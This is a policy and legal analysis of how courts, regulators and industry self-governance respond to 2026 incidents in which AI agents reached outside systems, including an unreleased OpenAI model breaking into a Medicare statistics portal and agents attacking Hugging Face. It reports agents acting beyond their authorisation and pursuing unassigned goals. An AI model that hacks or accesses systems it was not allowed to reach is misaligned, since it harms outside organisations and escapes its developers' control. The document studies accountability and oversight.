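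The Australian case was more serious, because an agent took data that was not public. On 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for another nine days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails and text messages. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI formally told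 the government.

In OpenAI's defence, it reviewed billions of training and test runs, then found and reported a breach that Services Australia had not noticed. That review explains the delay until August much better than the four weeks that followed. Altman conceded in September that the company had not worked as fast as it would like, and said it was putting the most severe incidents first.

By then OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and expected its review to take months. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg point out in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the developers mostly did not know at the time what their agents were doing. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to search its own records and decide whom to tell. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both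 acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

### How far the inquiries have got

The FTC has gone furthest in the United States. It opened an investigation in the summer, confirmed it on 30 September and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about two weeks later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and demands records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. It has not accused either company of breaking the law, and Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that officials had not described the specific conduct they were examining.

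FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as aiming mainly to advance the American industry. The two roles may conflict, though so far he has sounded willing to hold developers responsible. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that in September he suggested developers should pay for the harm if their cybersecurity tests lead agents to hack someone.

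Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. He asked 16 questions, demanded records by 1 October and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had continued testing after seeing its agents misbehave, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied to both that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

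In *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Mother Jones doubts that the Senate investigation will achieve much. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) House members had asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August, and the company handed over only some of them, a week late. A congressional inquiry can embarrass a company and help bring about a law, but a subcommittee can't fine anyone or order compensation.

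The Justice Department can prosecute, and on 5 November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. The task force absorbed the group that the department formed in January to challenge state AI laws. Its founding memorandum focuses on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies "engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Those words could cover a developer whose AI agent hacks someone, but they mostly describe people who misuse AI deliberately.

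If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. This could prevent federal offices from taking inconsistent positions on a new legal problem. The law firm Bracewell expects the requirement to also slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place to argue their case. The task force will write guidance on which AI-related conduct to prosecute, and that guidance may matter more than any early case.

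Australia's government has promised more than Washington has, although it too has punished nobody. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October after Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

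The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report. Officials may have thought a prosecution would fail, or valued OpenAI's cooperation more. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

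### Negligence and product liability

A victim would probably start with a claim of negligence, the law covering harm caused by carelessness. Hugging Face, for example, would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused a loss the courts compensate. It would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

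Much would depend on what OpenAI knew. METR's reviewers did not establish when the company learned that its agents were acting without authorisation, though they noted unauthorised activity going back to May. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. A plaintiff could find out more, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its employees testify. Each incident also makes the next easier to foresee, so while OpenAI could plausibly say in July that an attack on this scale had surprised it, no developer could say so now.

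A plaintiff could find it harder to prove a loss than to prove carelessness. In many states, a person can't sue for negligence over financial harm unless there was also an injury or property damage. Hugging Face had to repair its systems, so it might meet that requirement. If an AI agent read an agency's public web pages in an odd way, the agency has probably lost nothing that a court would compensate.

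Under product liability law, sellers are responsible for harm caused by defective products, in some cases even if they took reasonable care. The law fits cases in which a chatbot harms its user much better than it fits these incidents. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it had not sold and never intended to release. Companies could therefore face stricter liability for released models than for more capable models they are still testing.

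### What courts have allowed so far

The early rulings concern what chatbots told people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, a ruling that would have given the company a constitutional defence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

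A judge who lets a case proceed at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling does not establish that the company did anything wrong. OpenAI won a case that got further, a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and partly because Walters had not shown negligence. She was impressed that OpenAI did more than its competitors to reduce mistakes. If other judges reason the same way, a developer could defend itself by showing that it was no more careless than its competitors, even if the whole industry was careless.

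States are now bringing their own cases. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws over ChatGPT's effects on young people. Texas has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

None of these cases involves an agent that enters a stranger's computer. Hugging Face ought to have a stronger claim than a chatbot user, because a user has accepted the company's terms and seen its warnings, while Hugging Face had not agreed to anything.

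### Consumer protection

Under the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC could prove deception if it found a misleading claim that mattered to customers, such as a statement that a company contains its models securely when its staff knew otherwise. The subpoenas cover marketing materials, which suggests that the agency is looking for such claims.

An unfairness claim fits less naturally. The FTC must show that consumers suffered a substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh it. The agency has applied this test to companies that failed to protect their customers' data. But the main victims of the 2026 incidents were outside organisations, and most of them report little damage. The FTC would have a much better case if a breach exposed the personal records of many people.

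Even if it wins, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to make changes, and fines follow if the company disobeys. If a company is about to test a more capable model, an order could be more useful than a fine because the FTC could require particular safeguards and outside checks.

### Can a company commit a computer crime by accident?

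The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It can make people guilty of damage they did not intend, but only if they intentionally entered a computer without permission. An AI agent is not a person, so a court can't convict it or find that it had criminal intent. To convict the company, prosecutors would have to prove that a human being had the intent, and then attribute that person's crime to the company.

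An engineer who starts a cybersecurity test intends the agent to break into something, but only a system that the company has built or has permission to attack. If the agent attacks any other system, the engineer can truthfully say that they never meant it to. Prosecutors could answer with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who believes that something is very probably happening, and deliberately avoids finding out, counts as knowing it. They would need evidence that staff saw agents heading for outside systems and chose not to look. Hawley's accusation that OpenAI knew and carried on matters for criminal law as well as for negligence, but knowing that an agent was misbehaving in a test is different from knowing that it was breaking into Hugging Face.

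The agencies' websites pose another difficulty because courts have generally been reluctant to treat reading a public web page as unauthorised access, even when the reader breaks the site's rules. The failed attempt on the Education Department's site could count as an attempted crime, but only if a person intended it.

Victims can also sue under the hacking law without having to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. They still have to show an intentional violation, and Congress expressly excluded claims about negligent software design, an exclusion that a developer would cite.

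Australia is considering a way around the problem of intent. Its review recommended that officials explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company whose model does harm if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would not need to show that an executive intended a break-in, and the argument in court would be about the company's precautions. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". It would be difficult to decide which steps are reasonable, because the technology still surprises its developers.

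A harsh criminal law could also discourage companies from disclosing breaches that outsiders would often not discover on their own. The Australian review noted this risk and recommended that the government consider protections for developers who report incidents promptly. Some American states already require certain reports. The penalty for hiding an incident should be much harsher than the penalty for having one, or developers will have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

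### Can executives be personally liable?

Executives can be sued for wrongs they personally direct or take part in, but they are not liable for everything their company does. The Texas case against Altman will test how far his own decisions and statements make him responsible for ChatGPT. A plaintiff suing over a rogue agent would have to connect the executive to a particular choice, such as approving a test after staff warned that the safeguards did not work.

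Congress has sometimes made executives criminally liable for violations they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in a food warehouse. He was guilty under federal food law because he had the authority to prevent the violation and did not. No federal law imposes such a duty on the heads of AI companies.

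Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants executives to face criminal liability because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Executives would take the threat of prison seriously, but it could be unfair to one who followed good advice and still had an accident. The case for criminal liability is much stronger when the law punishes executives for ignoring known dangers.

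### Is existing law enough?

Days after the signing of the White House Accord, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued that product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law apply to AI companies, even though their executives describe a legal vacuum. She noted that several judges had already let suits against AI companies go forward. Citing the Hugging Face attack, she urged state and federal officials to immediately hold executives accountable for their systems' "dangerous and illegal actions".

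Her argument has several strengths. These laws already bind the companies, so nobody has to wait for Congress, which has repeatedly failed to pass even narrow technology laws. Negligence law also adapts to new kinds of models without new statutes, because a jury asks what a reasonable company would have done. And unlike a voluntary promise, a lawsuit can make a company turn over internal documents.

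She moves too quickly from what the companies' systems did to the responsibility of the people in charge. Calling an AI agent's actions illegal skips the question of intent, which is the hardest part of a criminal case. Most of her argument still holds, though, because negligence and consumer protection claims don't require proof that anyone meant to do harm.

Timing is a bigger problem for Khan. Courts mostly act after an injury, and slowly. In her own example, Meta began its self-governance efforts around 2018, and almost a decade passed before jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence of harm to children. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. The threat of a lawsuit can change behaviour in advance, but only if companies expect damages to reflect the harm they risk. The 2026 incidents did little damage that a court could measure in money, so OpenAI's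 likely liability is small even if the same failures could have been disastrous in a hospital or a power grid. Punitive damages could increase it, but courts generally reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness.

Damages also stop working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A firm worth $100 billion loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster, and most victims would go unpaid. Walsh's complaint that fines are too small for rich companies is consistent with this because it concerns ordinary misconduct. To address this problem for nuclear power, Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and capped their total liability. It also required a licence to run a reactor.

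Khan accepts that existing law can't do everything, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and the breakup of the largest AI companies. But she believes that judges go easy on corporate lawbreaking and that Trump's administration has stopped enforcing the law against the wealthy. If she is right, the same judges and officials would weaken the laws she relies on, and her programme would depend heavily on state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. They can sue without federal permission but would still have to persuade those judges.

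## Can AI companies police themselves?

Victims can sue over a rogue AI agent only after it has caused damage. To prevent that damage, the United States relies mostly on rules that AI developers write, apply and check themselves. A company can easily follow such rules as long as the burden is small, but in February 2026 Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, dropped the rule that would have burdened it most.

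### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place before it goes further. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the policy required.

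Anthropic removed that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use on the same day, but there is no public evidence that one event caused the other.

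Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the advanced models it needs for safety research. It also said its tests were less conclusive than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. And it had hoped governments would follow with binding rules, but Congress had not passed any.

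The argument about competition is a good one, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, the company could have lost its place among the leaders by keeping it. A promise to pause only when the company has a comfortable lead gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did announce the change openly, which was better than keeping a promise on paper that it no longer meant to honour.

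OpenAI already had a similar exception. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as it first says publicly that it is doing so.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can penalise those that don't. A developer may still replace its framework with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

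### Amodei's plan to slow everyone down

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down together. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of agents had pursued a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

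People had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thought that made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this. He wanted companies to keep training, but to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had.

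His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer would give an outside team, from an organisation such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. It had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

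This would fix a weakness in the frameworks, because an outsider who reads only what a company publishes can't tell whether its staff skipped a test. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them, whereas an evaluator invited by an AI company can only report what it finds, and the company can end the invitation. Legal powers also help only if supervisors use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, by the Federal Reserve's own count.

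In the next part of the plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, particularly China's, while keeping controls on chip exports. In the sequel, Amodei welcomed an agreement the White House had since reached with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

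### How competitors and Trump responded

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That is a much smaller commitment, because Amodei mainly fears models that companies are still training and testing. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale.

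Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support for the proposal, but Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter on AI. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

Critics in the United States doubted whether Amodei was the right person to make the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay gives this criticism some support. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and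 the leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally.

Embedded evaluators would be as useful at Anthropic as anywhere else, whatever Amodei's motives for proposing them. Suspicion about his motives is more justified for the speed limit, because companies that agree on one decide how much competition they will face.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The difficulty is the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust law that bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

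Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they had benefits. An agreement between AI companies to build or release models more slowly looks a lot like limiting output. The companies would argue that they are setting a safety standard, which courts judge by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition.

Even under the gentler test, safety is a difficult defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors may not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Amodei's case for a speed limit is similar, since it rests largely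 on the claim that competition makes AI dangerous.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk, because companies that agree on how to test for hacking ability, or warn each other about an attack, still compete on everything customers care about. But a cautious lawyer may advise against them too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warned that fear of an antitrust case could deter joint testing and information sharing even when the benefits are clear. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated, verified pause last summer, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) said that antitrust law might prevent it.

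Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so the companies would still be at risk even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute. A president's approval would not remove the risk either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along.

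Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Trump could use this power to protect a common safety standard, but he is unlikely to use it for a slowdown in AI development, which he opposes.

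### What the companies promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the document "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

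The accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. The table summarizes each clause.

| Clause | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | Each company | The company's internal team | People inside the company | The company should fix the problem promptly |
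| An internal team to test those controls | Each company | The external auditor and the board committee | The board committee | The team should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | The company and its auditor; there is no common method | Nobody checks the auditor | The board committee | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
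| An independent committee of the board | Each company | Nobody outside the company | The committee has no duty to publish | No penalty, though shareholders may be able to sue |
| Regular meetings to set standards and best practices | The companies together | Nobody | The companies have no duty to publish | Nothing |

The controls must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last requirement is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. It also covers models in training, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which concentrated on testing models before release. But the Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop.

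The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" by the company. Suppose a company lets its test agents browse the open web and records what they do. If the recording works, the auditor can give the control a good report, even though the agents can reach other people's websites. To find the control inadequate, the auditor would need a standard that the company had not written. Governments could supply one, but the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

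The Accord calls for less than embedded evaluators, although Amodei wrote in November that it advocated similar steps. An outside firm could meet the auditing clause by visiting occasionally and reviewing documents chosen by the company, while Amodei's evaluators would have ongoing access to the company's systems.

The board committee may have the most legal effect. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee serious risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak, partly because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Once a committee receives written warnings about AI agents breaking into computers, its members will find it hard to say they didn't know. But shareholders sue over losses to the company, not harm to the public, and the Accord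 doesn't explain what makes a committee independent. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to check him.

The Accord gives no committee the power to halt the release of a model. OpenAI's safety committee already has that power because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on it when the company restructured in 2025.

The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, but this does not commit them to a date or to supporting any particular law.

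### The milestones of 3 December

More than two months later, the White House and the six companies set deadlines for some of these promises. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls that keep its models out of other people's systems. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA reported.

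The September text required little immediately. The companies agreed to outside audits with no deadline for hiring an auditor. The standards are due on the same day as the committees' meetings, so a committee that meets early could be reviewing compliance with rules its company hasn't finished writing.

The dates still help because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 more easily than they can prove that its controls are not "robust". The White House did not announce any penalty for being late, but a company that falsely claimed in public to have met a milestone could face an FTC deception case. The dates therefore give an otherwise unenforceable promise a small amount of legal force.

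### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the SEC during Trump's first term. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and used to work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, take part from outside government.

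The task force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' last milestone. Its topics include cybersecurity, biosecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation could do. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the members named in press reports represents any of the first three groups.

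The White House has published little about the task force's powers, and press accounts of its charter differ. According to one, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches and hacking incidents to the government. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials said the task force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks and would recommend improvements under powers the government already has. These accounts can both be true, because a task force can study a new law while relying on companies in the meantime.

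No statute created the task force, so it has no power to fine a company or stop a release. Its members do have such powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Michael has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. This makes it difficult for a company to refuse a request from the task force, even though nobody has defined what the task force may ask for. Trump can also extend the task force's work beyond 120 days or move its functions to an agency, which could make a temporary advisory group permanent without a vote in Congress.

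Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue" and has cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both agencies talk constantly with the firms they oversee, but they also write binding rules and punish violations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the task force would produce concrete protections or only good publicity.

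### The arguments for and against self-regulation

Speed is a strong argument for self-regulation. Six companies agreed on the Accord within weeks of the essay that made a slowdown a national topic, while Congress has debated general rules for frontier AI for three years without passing any. Amodei, who wants legislation, also wrote that laws take time, so companies should "voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

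Developers' staff also see how a model behaves during training, long before government testers do, and can change a safeguard the same day. Writing today's tests into law could force companies to keep running them after they stop being useful. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended.

Supporters also argue that a voluntary standard can become law once companies have shown that it works. Crowell & Moring note that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already includes many of the Accord's principles, and that a new California law will validate AI auditors.

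Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, stresses the need to ensure that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He wrote before the Accord, but his objection applies to it. Companies' expertise doesn't resolve this objection, because a company may judge a risk correctly and still take it for profit.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the 2023 voluntary commitments a step in the right direction but said the country needed more than industry promises. He also gave Trump's June 2026 testing order a qualified welcome, according to Fortune (2026). His position is easier to defend than outright rejection, since a voluntary audit is better than none. However, Congress could treat voluntary schemes as a reason not to go further.

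### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The United States has already tried something like the Accord. In July 2023, seven companies made promises at the White House, and more joined that September. At the launch, Biden spoke of AI's risks to society, the economy and national security as well as its opportunities (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping these promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well but disclose little about it, so the low scores don't prove bad security. But the public could not tell which companies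 were careful, and the commitments did not provide for an inspector who could check.

Some promises had visible effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published test results for many of their major models, and a group of developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety, days after the White House event. Companies fell short on others when a release was urgent. They had promised to publish reports on the abilities and limits of their most powerful new models, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short safety document. Google received some bad press but no other penalty.

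The companies that made the commitments also failed to anticipate the problem that led to the Accord. The commitments focused on what customers might do with a finished product, but three years later the worst incidents came from a company's own tests. This weakens the claim that industry expertise is enough for companies to police themselves, though few officials foresaw the problem either.

Voluntary rules did gain some legal force for a while. The companies had promised to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Within about three months, Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory, but Trump later revoked the order.

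### How accountants policed themselves

The Accord's design resembles the way large American companies check their accounts. These companies have internal controls over money, an internal audit team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an audit committee of the board. For 25 years the accounting profession also supervised its own auditors, under a system set up in 1977 in which the big firms reviewed each other's work every three years.

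In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, about half of it for work other than auditing. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, another big accounting firm, announced that Andersen had passed its latest review. The review left out the Enron audit because the rules excluded work that was the subject of a lawsuit.

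Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board under the SEC to write auditing standards and to inspect and punish auditors. Executives had to certify their companies' accounts and could be imprisoned for knowingly certifying false ones. Large companies had to publish their auditor's opinion of their internal controls. The act also required independent directors to choose the auditor and limited what else the auditor could sell to the company. The Accord has almost none of these rules, so an AI auditor would be about as dependent on its client as Andersen was.

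The history supports Warner's view more than it supports either side's strongest claims. The profession's system of self-regulation was useful, and Congress kept much of it. But Congress acted only after investors had lost billions, and the law did not make auditors reliable. In 2023, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed.

Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up an institute to inspect and rate each other's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits it with real improvements in safety. The operators had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because one bad accident could close the whole industry, and they mostly did not compete for customers. They also answered to a government regulator. The institute criticised the Peach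 Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant's owner replaced its top managers only after 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. No federal agency has the power to shut down an AI developer's systems over faulty safety controls.

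## Should Washington or the states write the rules?

State legislatures wrote the binding safety rules that frontier developers now face. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, while Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have repeatedly tried to override the state rules. Some of their proposals included no federal replacement, while later ones would substitute similar federal duties.

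### What the states require

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also explain how they use recognised standards, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*.

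New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and lets officials write further rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature later replaced the text with a version closer to California's law. In the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, legislators say safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

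Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which resembles the California and New York laws, shortly before two members of Congress proposed a national replacement in June 2026, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

These laws mostly make companies write down their precautions and report their failures. California's law does not require an outside audit, and no official can use it to stop a release.

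### Who can override a state law

Under the Constitution, Congress can preempt state rules by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts state rules implicitly if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal regulation leaves no room for state rules. The last ground hardly applies to frontier AI because there is so little federal regulation of it.

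A federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to make binding rules on the subject and it uses that power properly. The Food and Drug Administration once announced, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits over the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave that announcement no weight, partly because the agency had not given the public a chance to comment on it.

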